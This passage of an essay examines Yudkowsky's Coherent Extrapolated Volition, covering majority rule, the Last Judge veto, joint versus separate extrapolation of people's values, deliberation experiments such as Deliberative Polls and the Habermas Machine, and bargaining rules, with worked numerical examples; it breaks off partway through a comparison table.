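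Most people belong to a minority on some question, so they would have reason to fear a majority with unlimited power. Yudkowsky thinks they might fear it enough to rule out even the smallest interference. But this depends on majorities shifting from one question to the next. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV whose work Yudkowsky acknowledges on Arbital, imagines a fixed majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chooses the option able to beat every rival in a one-to-one vote would do it, however little the 51% cared. In ordinary politics, the prospect of civil war would stop such a lukewarm majority, but it wouldn't stop one with an all-powerful AI on its side.

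Yudkowsky's rules about coherence would probably block this outcome, but he no longer wanted them to bind the first round.

Hibbard preferred a superintelligence that keeps interacting with humanity over one that computes a "final" collective volition in advance. Continued interaction might let people object to a bad decision after feeling its effects, but it would help the 20% only if the AI still listened to them.

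### "Not over me, but over themselves"

Christian Rovner, a correspondent whose questions Yudkowsky prints, was uncomfortable that nothing in the procedure rules out the case of the 80% and the 20%. Yudkowsky replies that Rovner believes certain things are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, while CEV puts them to a vote. But an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so if most of extrapolated humanity does not share that belief, the majority may win.

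Rovner rightly suspects that some steps are missing here. An AI might have to learn from people what a right is, but it doesn't follow that a right should protect someone only if most people believe in it. Yudkowsky asks whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner replies, "Not over me, but over themselves." He asks only that the majority not rule everyone else. Yudkowsky points out that this would build an individual procedure into the AI's structure. When Rovner protests that libertarians do not impose their will on others, Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

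This is partly right. A world in which nobody can affect anyone else without consent is a specific kind of world, and many people might hate it. Yudkowsky once ruled out even the slightest nonconsensual touch, but came to doubt that rule because so much of human nature, including some of the best of it, would disappear. Still, the two impositions are far from equal, since Rovner's rule takes away the 80% majority's power to disenfranchise other people, while the majority's rule takes away the 20%'s say in the future and perhaps their characters as well.

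Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion, and that the one-way argument does not change this. He would still go ahead because he is not sure that libertarianism is correct, and he calls this moral caution. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights for the AI to enforce, he would get at least three wrong.

Caution does not clearly favor Yudkowsky's side. Someone who is unsure whether minorities have inalienable rights also has a reason not to put those rights to a vote. Which choice is more cautious depends on how bad each mistake would be, and here Yudkowsky could give a better reply than the one he gives. A system of private spheres might produce the rule that lets people torture beings they have created on their own computers, without any vote, if its designers forgot to count created beings as individuals. Starting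 from individuals could therefore lead to one of the horrors that Rovner fears from starting with a collective procedure.

Cederborg has since made Rovner's worry more precise with a thought experiment. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. The billions of other people want the AI to change him so that he stops liking it, and they all feel equally strongly. They disagree about nothing else, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while an AI that gives each person real influence over which wishes about that person it adopts will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can be of both kinds.

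Real people have views about autonomy, and a real majority might well leave Dave alone. But Dave's safety would then depend on what the majority happens to want, which is what troubled Rovner. Cederborg suggests a compromise in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a wish about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of its being counted. Unlike a system of private spheres, this would let parents' hopes for their baby count. The weakness is that a majority that wants to reshape people for their own good would also claim to be concerned for their well-being, and programmers would have to decide in advance whether to believe it.

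### An off switch without a steering wheel

Yudkowsky's own safeguard against the 80% is a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The programmers might let the judge look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts. The judge could only approve or veto it, not ask for changes. Yudkowsky accepts a veto because he thinks anyone may refuse to take part in something, but he thinks programmers who adjust a running CEV until they like the result have taken over the world.

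A team could steer the future by rejecting outcomes until one suited it. Yudkowsky therefore suggests allowing about three tries, which gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the information in a choice among three options). If humanity's own CEV failed, they might next extrapolate an idealized generic human, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He considers a team that needs more than three tries incompetent, even if it saves the human species.

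A judge who looks at the outcome might veto moral progress. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have judged the America of 2000. Some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. Arbital's ancient Greeks have the same problem. They will be tempted to put the glorious deaths back in if they look, but if they refuse on principle, they might miss a design fault that turns the world into paperclips. To limit the temptation, the programmers could arrange to learn nothing from a veto except that it happened. Arbital's example is a volunteer in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning a veto.

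The judge may also make the wrong decision. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees weeping parents in the predicted future, reads wise philosophical justifications for what happened to their children, and must decide whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. He doubts he would answer ten such questions correctly himself.

Cederborg adds practical worries in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. His judge is an extrapolated person, whereas Yudkowsky's seems to be an ordinary one, but some of the worries apply to both. A team afraid of a rival might disable a judge who kept refusing, thinking the mechanism was broken. A team that trusted its judge might launch a design without examining it as carefully as it otherwise would have. Cederborg doesn't oppose having such a judge, but he points out elsewhere that one can be added to almost any design, including one that protects individuals,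 so being able to add one is no reason to prefer a collective start.

### The contributors' vote

Arbital returns to the case of the 80% in its "selfish bastards" problem, this time with a larger majority. Here 90% of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation, would happily legalize owning artificial conscious beings as slaves, provided that they were among the owners. They would enjoy their power so much that the minority, which includes the people building the AI, could not stop them even by bargaining. Arbital argues that the builders' usual reasons for giving up control then fail. They would have to weigh fairness to the 90% against fairness to the slaves, and they would not owe the 90% anything for their support, because the 90% gave none.

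The proposed remedy has three stages. The AI first extrapolates everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates the CEV of those who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This second CEV votes yes or no on the first but cannot amend it. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV then votes on this fallback. If that vote is also no, the AI shuts down safely and the designers reconsider.

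Two further rules are meant to prevent strategic voting. The AI removes from the extrapolated population any worry about the coming check, so that the threat of a veto does not shape what people want. It also removes from the contributors any thought that the fallback or a redesign might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. Someone who would disregard everyone else if he had the power has little reason to complain when others disregard that part of him. This is a real answer to the slave-owners, and it goes further than Yudkowsky would in 2004. He warned then that anyone who tampers with CEV to get the result they think is right may as well abandon it.

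It also gives contributors a power that nobody else has. The 20% in the earlier example are safe if the contributors share their values, and the artificial slaves have no vote at any stage. Cederborg's criticism of extrapolated judges applies especially strongly here. If the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, that mistake can distort both the population's CEV and the contributors' CEV, and the contributors' CEV may approve the population's because they share the same flaw.

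The filter also misses some people who would coerce others. It removes people's willingness to ignore others, but a majority can listen carefully to a minority, care about its welfare, and still overrule it. Such a majority could decide that Dave would be better off if he no longer liked cracking his knuckles. The contributors probably wouldn't find that too horrible to allow, so the AI would change him.

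## Whether extrapolating people together changes the result

Extrapolating people jointly can lead to different wishes than extrapolating them separately, even for two people and a single decision, so designers can't choose between the methods just by which is easier to build.

Symbols make the contrast exact. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ stand for the values that n people hold now. In separate extrapolation, the AI applies an operator E to each person's values and feeds the results into a combination rule C:

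C(E(v₁), E(v₂), …, E(vₙ))

Joint extrapolation uses a single operator J, which takes everyone's values at once and returns a list of extrapolated wishes, one for each person:

C(J(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ))

Both may use the same combination rule. Under J, however, the first person's extrapolated wish can depend on v₂, for example because her neighbor talks her out of a grudge. If nobody's wish depended on anyone else's values, J would return the same list as E, and the two decisions would match.

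An AI that uses E can still teach a villager how many of her neighbors speak her language, how they feel about it and what they would say in its favor, but the neighbors never hear her reply.

### What each villager expects of the others

Suppose every speaker of a village language must choose between keeping it and switching to a more widely spoken one. A language is more useful the more people speak it, so keeping it is worth 10 times the share of other villagers who keep it. Switching is worth 6 whatever the others do.

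The AI first extrapolates each villager alone and asks what she would choose. She cannot consult the others, so she guesses that half of them will keep the language. Keeping it then looks worth 5, while switching is worth 6, so she switches. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the language dies and each villager gets 6.

If the AI extrapolates the villagers together, they can talk before they choose. Once they are all confident that the others will keep the language, keeping it is worth 10, so they all keep it. Talking has changed their expectations but not their tastes.

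A villager who expects more than 60% of the others to keep the language will keep it too, and one who expects less will give it up. It is stable for everybody to keep the language, because a villager who switches alone drops from 10 to 6. It is also stable for everybody to switch, because a villager who goes back alone drops from 6 to 0.

Arbital's condition about knowing everything the AI knows appears to require the AI to tell each villager what the others will do. This doesn't solve the problem, because what the others will do depends on what the AI tells them. They will all keep the language if it announces that they will, and they will all switch if it announces that instead. Either announcement would come true, so requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't settle which one it should make. Conversation works better here because people can make promises, and nobody in this village gains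 by breaking a promise that she expects the others to keep.

A simpler remedy doesn't require the villagers to meet. The AI can ask each of them to rank whole outcomes rather than say what she would do herself. A villager extrapolated alone ranks "everyone keeps the language", worth 10 to her, above "everyone switches", worth 6. All the others give the same ranking, so any reasonable combination rule will choose to keep the language, and the AI can tell the villagers that they agree. Separate extrapolation went wrong only because the AI asked about individual choices.

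The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. Yudkowsky wants the AI to approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide. If a designer implemented this by predicting each person's own decision and adding up the predictions, the result would include everyone's mistaken guesses about everyone else.

### Who gives way

Influence is harder to reproduce by asking a better question, because it changes what people care about. Suppose Ruth and Ivan have to decide whether to pay for a school that teaches in the village language. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ruth gives the language a weight of 0.2 and Ivan gives it 0.8. The AI will open the school only if both weights are at least 0.4. If the AI extrapolates them separately and neither changes their mind, Ruth's weight stays at 0.2 and the AI doesn't open the school.

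If the two people talk and influence each other equally, each moves to the average of their views, 0.5, and the plan passes. Joint extrapolation has created an agreement that the AI could not have found by examining either person alone.

Equal influence is a strong assumption, though. Economists and statisticians often model influence as repeated averaging, in which each person keeps part of their own view at every round and takes the rest from the other. Suppose Ruth keeps 0.9 of her view each time, while Ivan keeps only 0.6 of his. Ruth's first new weight is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and Ivan's is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. They then continue from there:

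| Round | Ruth | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.38 |
| In the end | 0.32 | 0.32 |

They agree completely, and the plan fails. Ivan gives way four times as readily as Ruth (0.4 against 0.1), so her starting view counts four times as much as his in the final result, which is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If these two numbers were swapped, they would settle at 0.68 and the school would open. With these starting views, the plan passes as long as Ivan gives way no more than twice as readily as Ruth.

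The model doesn't account for why Ruth holds on to her view. She may have thought about the question for years or simply hate being contradicted, and she gains the same influence either way. Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were could help, since it would weaken a stubbornness that Ruth regrets. But it wouldn't change someone who is proud of never budging. Designers could give everyone equal influence, but careful people would then have no more effect than careless ones. Yudkowsky would rather let people decide which social influences count, but Ruth and Ivan may disagree about that too.

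In a larger population, influence can also eliminate an agreement that already exists. Suppose one person in a hundred speaks the language and gives it a weight of 0.9, while the other ninety-nine give it 0.1. If everyone influences everyone else equally, they all end up giving it 0.108. If the AI had extrapolated the speakers separately and asked them about their school, it would have found overwhelming support. After joint extrapolation it finds hardly any, and the speakers sincerely report that they no longer mind. Small languages often disappear in a similar way, as children grow up among people who speak something else.

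This complicates the hope that modelled speakers would explain to everybody else what the world stands to lose, because the few speakers would have to influence the many outsiders more than the outsiders influenced them. That is possible, since averaging is a crude model of persuasion. One good argument can convince a thousand people, and if outsiders have never heard the case for the language, they might all move toward 0.9. Whether the speakers persuade the outsiders or adopt their view depends on how much people respond to reasons and how much they respond to the number of people who hold a view.

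### The order in which people meet

Three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, give the language weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Whenever two of them meet, both adopt the average of their weights. Ada will meet Ben once, and Ben will meet Cleo once.

If Ada and Ben meet first, both go to 0.2. Ben then meets Cleo, and both go to 0.5, so two of the three now give the language at least 0.4. If Ben and Cleo meet first, both go to 0.6. Ben then meets Ada, and both go to 0.3, so only Cleo gives it at least 0.4. The same two meetings produce a different majority depending on their order.

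In this model, the effect of the order disappears if the three people keep meeting forever, because equal averaging brings them all to 0.4 whatever order they meet in. The effect would last if the AI stopped the extrapolation early, if people's views hardened with age, or if the first meeting changed whom they wanted to meet next. The last case seems the most realistic.

Separate extrapolation has a similar problem inside each person. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay about ideal-preference theories of value, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that full information is enough to settle what a person would value, because someone who reads every book and has every experience may still end up with different values depending on the order. Order already matters in ordinary lives. In one of his examples, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical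 residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians.

Carlsmith also imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical mistake. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If her idealization includes reading it, she will become an egoist and regard the book as a revelation; otherwise she will remain an altruist and regard it as brainwashing. Each version of her approves of the route that produced it, so we can't tell from her approval afterwards which route was right.

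She could instead rely on her present opinions about how she ought to reflect, but she may be torn about that as well. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter with the best voting procedure. Joint extrapolation faces this problem literally, because the modelled people need some rules for their discussions before they can discuss which rules to have.

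He considers two responses to the problem. One is that different routes may converge. The other is to tolerate some indeterminacy, since even idealized selves who disagree about a great deal would nearly all reject some things, such as a life devoted to eating bricks. This suits Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing things and bringing them about, because an AI could prevent what nearly every route rejects and hold back elsewhere. Yudkowsky's measure of spread would capture disagreement between runs of the same procedure, but it would not determine how much weight the AI should give to runs of a procedure with different rules about who meets whom.

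Carlsmith thinks the problem remains even when people are extrapolated together. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can copy itself, bring in any humans it likes, build a civilization and report back on what it has come to value. He would trust its early reports a good deal. As the ghosts grew stranger, he would start to wonder how far two such civilizations with almost the same beginnings might diverge, and whether either had developed in a direction he wanted. He concludes that such hypothetical selves are only advisers, and that a person still has to choose which of them to trust. This is hard to apply to an AI that acts for everybody, because billions of people may choose different advisers.

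### Weekends of discussion

Political theorists have long worked on both halves of this problem, though often separately. List (2017) observes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that many of those who ask what democracy ought to be insist on reasoned discussion, while formal theorists have concentrated on combining people's existing preferences. Deliberative Polls offer some evidence about how discussion changes those preferences. Organizers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then spend a weekend talking in small groups and questioning panels of experts before answering the original questions again.

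*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues, to test the hypothesis that discussion makes people's rankings single-peaked, though not unanimous. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their own favorite in either direction.

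In energy policy, for example, coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, then gas, then coal. Someone who cares most about cost ranks them in reverse, and a third person might put gas first. They disagree about what to do, but they agree that the choice is a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. Ranking wind first, coal second and gas last doesn't fit this trade-off, because gas lies between the other two. When everyone's ranking fits, majority votes between pairs of options can't form a cycle, and the favorite of the person in the middle wins against every other option.

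The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points over the thirteen issues. The biggest rise was in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered how far neighboring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The share there rose from 51.5% before the weekend to 80.3% afterwards.

Agreement about what to do, by contrast, increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In a poll for SWEPCO, one of several Texas electric utilities that commissioned these events, 69% of those who gave a single first choice initially favored new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51% put conservation first, 29% preferred wind or solar, and the rest were divided among other options. The chance that two such people picked at random would have the same favorite fell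 from about 52% to 37%. Meanwhile, the proportion of people whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 40.5% to 55.6%.

If longer discussion worked as these weekends did, it might give the AI a well-ordered disagreement with an obvious compromise in the middle, but the coherence that CEV requires would stay the same or fall. The ordering could also distort or exclude some views. If a discussion about the village language turned into a choice between more and less public spending, a speaker who thinks of the language as something owed to her grandparents would have to describe her view as a position on spending, or it would not fit the ordering.

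The gains were also confined to issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On the three issues people had already argued about a lot (the Australian head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport), the average change was slightly negative. List and colleagues divided the participants by how many factual questions they could answer at the end. Among the better informed, the shared structure increased on every issue the researchers could examine, including these three. Among the less informed Australians, it fell from 0.860 to 0.682. People have argued about religion, nationality and family far longer than about electricity in Texas, so a designer shouldn't expect conversation alone to give those disagreements a shared structure.

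People at these events both learn facts and affect one another over the weekend, and an extrapolation would have to separate these two causes. Participants' average scores on the knowledge questions rose by about 22 percentage points. List and colleagues accept that someone thinking alone could also work out how the options line up. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In both halves, most or all of the gain on revenue sharing came around the time they discussed it. That ties the gain to the weekend rather than to the earlier reading at home, but the discussion included sessions with experts as well as with other citizens.

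Some of the most striking changes of opinion seem to result from new information. Colorado Politics (2026) describes a deliberation in which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and then heard evidence that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and commit few crimes. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and is one of List's co-authors, argues from such cases in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025) that deliberation can reduce polarization. He may well be right about deliberation as a whole, but if the facts caused most of this change, an AI could have produced much of it by extrapolating each Republican alone with the same facts.

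### When the company is all of one kind

The effect of who people talk with is easier to see in another experiment, because similar discussions pushed people in opposite directions. In the experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), sixty-three citizens of Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups with each other, as did people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

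The two cities moved further apart after discussion, but they should have moved closer together if discussion had simply brought everyone closer to a single set of facts. Simple averaging can't explain this either, because a group whose members all influence each other equally should end at the average of its starting views. Perhaps people in a liberal group mostly heard new arguments for liberal conclusions, or perhaps nobody wanted to look lukewarm. Whatever the cause, the experiment suggests that the result of a discussion depends partly on who takes part. It had few participants, all from one state, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

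An AI that extrapolated humanity jointly would face an important choice about who interacts with whom. If it modelled people as living mostly among others like them, as they do now, the groups might diverge long before they had much contact. If it mixed everyone at random from the start, they might converge, but by following the path of a society that has never existed. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to be realistic and also to make people nicer, and here those two aims could favor different ways of grouping people.

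In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues name several ways discussion might lead people astray. In homogenization, opinions become less varied. In polarization, a group's average moves toward the nearer extreme, and in domination, it moves toward the views of particular members. They contrast these with a person's "full-consideration" attitudes, which she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. That standard is very close to an extrapolated volition, but it describes what one person would think and does not specify whom she has talked to on the way.

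This vocabulary fits Ruth and Ivan fairly well. Their opinions had become less varied when they settled at 0.5, and Ruth had dominated when they settled at 0.32. Yet full consideration might also have produced either change, if Ruth happened to be nearer the truth about what they both care about. Telling a distortion from an improvement requires some idea of what the people would have concluded without the pressure, as well as the numbers before and after, and that brings back the question of whether to extrapolate them alone.

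### A mediator that predicts the vote

The Habermas Machine is an AI that takes part in the discussion itself. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, as they report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

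Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The machine combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The participants then ranked the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to revise it.

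The simulated election is a small working example of predicting people separately and then combining the results. The machine estimates what each member would endorse from what that member has written, then applies a voting rule to the estimates. But the whole procedure is partly joint, because every member reads a statement that draws on everyone's opinions and can change their mind in response. Members influence each other only through the machine and never talk directly.

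To compare the machine with people, the researchers set up 75 groups in which one member acted as a trained mediator and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. In other groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first version 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people liked the revision merely because they had put more effort into it, the researchers compared a revision that used the criticisms with one that ignored them. Participants ranked the revision that used the criticisms higher.

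The researchers also measured how evenly each group was split before and after the session. This bears more directly on extrapolation than a statement's popularity does, because it tracks changes in what people want. If 80% agreed with a proposal and 20% disagreed, the group scored 60 points, and an even split scored zero. Groups that used the machine became less divided, while groups whose members exchanged opinions without a mediator did not. Both kinds of group were exposed to other people's views, so exposure alone can't explain the difference.

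The convergence favored the majority, whose position gained support. But according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities more weight than that. The statements could therefore move toward the minority while some of its members moved toward the majority. An AI that extrapolated wishes would have to decide whether to act on the revised statements or on people's changed opinions, and a small community might prefer the statements.

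Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the British population. On controversial issues, separate groups tended to shift in similar directions, and the researchers found that biases in the AI did not explain this. The result mildly eases the worry about path dependence, since each group had its own members and discussion. In Colorado, where the organizers had sorted people by city, the groups diverged. Mixed groups that use the same careful format may reach more similar views than groups left to form on their own.

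The later essay also identifies a weakness that would matter to people like the villagers, which is that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who express themselves in non-standard English or in other languages. If the machine wrongly predicts how those people would rank the drafts, it may discard the statement they would have liked best before anybody sees it. They could still criticize the drafts they are shown, but they couldn't vote for the missing one. The Habermas Machine ran on a small model that was already dated by the time of the essay, so its error rates are weak evidence about newer systems. The unfairness would remain in any system that predicted some members' preferences more accurately than others', even if it predicted everyone's fairly well.

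*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. This objection applies especially to growing up together. People who write to a machine in private can agree on a text without coming to know, trust or forgive one another. Fred might lose his contempt for a neighboring people by trading and eating with them, but a well-drafted joint statement would not obviously have the same effect.

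Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a different arrangement in 2024, called a moral graph. A chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in a hard situation and writes this up as a value. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and these judgments form the links of the graph. People's values therefore come from separate interviews, but the group decides what counts as growth. The graph records opinions about how people ought to change, without requiring anyone to change. Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), an interview with Edelman, raises the possibility that even bitter political enemies share many values. If so, careful separate interviews could find that agreement without extrapolating people together.

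### From an hour to fifty years

Yudkowsky imagines asking for a man's opinion after fifty years of growing up, but these experiments lasted only an hour or a weekend. A lifetime could have effects that such short experiments don't detect, because a tiny effect can become almost complete when it is repeated. Suppose that Ruth and Ivan each move 1% of the way toward the other's view every time they meet. One meeting closes only 2% of the gap between them, which a small experiment would probably miss. After 200 meetings, less than 2% of the gap remains.

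Where two people who influence each other end up depends on how much each gives way relative to the other, not on how quickly they change their minds. If both changed their minds ten times more slowly, they would reach the same point later. So an experiment that measures only how far opinions moved in an afternoon reveals little about the final result. It would be more useful to know who moved toward whom, and whether the same people kept yielding when the group met again. The growth in support for majority positions under the Habermas Machine is a finding of this kind, although nobody knows whether it would continue for decades. People might tire of giving way, or discover after a few years that they had agreed to something they couldn't live with.

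The participants also remained much the same people throughout. They arrived as adults with formed characters, discussed a question the organizers had chosen, and went home to the families and friends who had helped to form their opinions. Growing up together would change those families and friends as well. It would include marriages, apprenticeships, quarrels over money and raising children, all without a moderator to make sure that everyone gets a turn. A Deliberative Poll may therefore overstate how fairly people would treat each other over fifty years and understate how much they could change.

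The history of real communities provides evidence over longer periods, but it does not show how the same people would have developed apart. An AI could simulate both cases, if its models of people were good enough, and could also vary who lived near whom. In one run the villagers might spend their extrapolated decades mostly with each other and come to treasure their language, and in another they might live scattered among billions of strangers and forget it. Both would count as having grown up farther together, so Yudkowsky's clause does not settle how the AI should choose between the results.

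## Extrapolating each person alone and then combining

If the AI extrapolates each person separately, it doesn't have to decide who meets whom during extrapolation. Tarleton described one version in 2010, called "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". The AI corrects each person's factual mistakes and lets her reflect for as long as she needs. The extrapolated people then negotiate a single set of goals for the superintelligence. The scheme needs a method for extrapolating one person and a rule for combining billions of results into one decision, and both raise problems.

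### One person, many advisers

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) call the extrapolation of one person's volition "personal CEV". They think an AI may have to solve at least part of this problem before it can work out what humanity wants, so they ask whether the standard objections to ideal adviser theories apply to personal CEV.

The theories are concerned with what a better-informed version of a person would advise the actual person to do, because the two have different needs. For example, a woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look it up.

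The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections in 1994. The first is that there are too many voices. People's outlooks change, so the adviser that the AI gets by extrapolating a woman at twenty may disagree with the one it gets by extrapolating her at fifty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, so the AI needs a rule for combining them and trading one against the other, even when it is extrapolating only one person.

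Two more objections concern how the adviser becomes informed. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser might have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a gambler's life after forty years as a monk may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. Designers could require that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps anyone who stayed sane through this would no longer resemble the original woman.

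Connie Rosati, who named ideal adviser theories, raises a related worry. Appreciating a life from the inside takes particular traits and feelings. Someone with the traits to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike the woman that it is unclear why she should take that person's reactions as the measure of her own good.

Yudkowsky evidently wrote the long comment below the article, in which he denies that living a life is the right way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want his volition to treat that predicted craving as a reason to give him any. He wants the adviser to judge future experiences by his present values, which include some concern for his later desires. This removes the need for amnesia, though he admits that much of the difficulty then lies in constructing such an adviser. One difficulty is telling an addiction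 from an acquired taste. An outsider might come to love the village language only after speaking it for ten years, and she may not be able to tell from her present values whether that love would be an insight or a habit.

Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might conclude that the actual person is better off dead, just as we might think this of our own lives after severe brain damage. The commenter attributes this reaction to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Such judgements depend on where a person starts and can give her circular preferences, so the AI would have to correct them anyway. An adviser without the bias would see that the actual person would experience improvements as large gains. Another commenter suggests that the adviser would recommend raising her to its own level, although that assumes she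 would still be the same person after the change.

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament inside each person. The AI models several versions of her, starting from different ages and following different paths, and some of them vote and trade on her behalf. No version has to live more than one life, but this also means that none can compare all the lives. If most paths lead to insanity, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the objection about being better off dead probably still applies. A commenter asks why a parliament should be able to compare one person's selves if it can't settle how to compare different people.

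Their main defence is that personal CEV only estimates what is good for someone, rather than defining it. The estimate has to be good enough for an AI to start with, so it can get some strange cases wrong. This is a fair answer to occasional errors, but it helps less if the method regularly undervalues the things that people learn to love by living with them.

Some people's wishes don't form a ranking. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer her all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, ask what she would want after learning that her preferences are circular, or let her choose her own toppings and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Letting her choose works well for pizza, but it isn't an option when the AI has to make one decision for everybody. Most rules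 for making such a decision require a number for each outcome.

### A hundred people and two plans

Suppose the AI has such numbers. A hundred people share a resource, which they can devote to a common project (W) or divide among themselves (D). If they leave it unused, everyone gets 0.

| | Each of ninety people | Each of ten people |
|---|---|---|
| W, the common project | 6 | 0 |
| D, dividing the resource | 5 | 5 |

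Adding up the numbers favors the project. W scores 90 × 6 + 10 × 0 = 540, and D scores 90 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 500. Choosing W over D gains the ninety 1 each, or 90 in total, and loses the ten 5 each, or 50 in total. This calculation assumes that one unit means the same for everybody. If the ten people's units were twice as large, their loss would come to 100 against a gain of 90, and the AI should divide the resource.

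A test of agreement, like Yudkowsky's coherence, can stop the project. The ninety support it mildly and the ten oppose it strongly. Adding up the strengths would still favor W by 90 to 50, but Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter agreement than to create it. If opposition counts double, it reaches 100 and the AI does not build W. The test can work without exact units, as long as it can distinguish one person's strong wish from another's mild one.

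The AI must then decide what counts as not acting. If it leaves the resource idle, everyone is 5 worse off than if it had divided it. If it asks whether to divide the resource or leave it idle, all hundred people will agree to divide it, although ninety of them would rather have the project. The result of the test depends on which options the AI asks people to compare.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a baseline, which is what they would get if they failed to agree. Lotteries are allowed. Let p be the chance of W. Each of the ninety then expects 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p, and each of the ten expects 5(1 − p). If the baseline is an idle resource, worth 0 to everyone, the rule maximizes

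(5 + p)⁹⁰ × (5(1 − p))¹⁰

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 90/(5 + p) = 10/(1 − p). This simplifies to 90 − 90p = 50 + 10p, so p = 0.4. Each of the ninety then expects 5.4, and each of the ten expects 3. If each plan's value is proportional to the amount spent on it, the group could instead put 40% of the resource into the project and divide the rest.

Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit. Multiplying one person's numbers by ten multiplies the product by ten for every p, so the best p stays the same. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If people would still divide the resource after talks failed, any chance of W would make the ten worse off, so p would be 0.

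Another baseline is a random dictator. If talks fail, the AI picks one of the hundred at random and does what that person wants. The chance of W is then 0.9, so each of the ninety expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9, and each of the ten expects 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Raising the chance of W would hurt the ten and lowering it would hurt the ninety, so no bargain can improve on this for both groups, and p stays at 0.9.

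| Rule | Chance of W | Ninety, each | Ten, each | Comparison between people |
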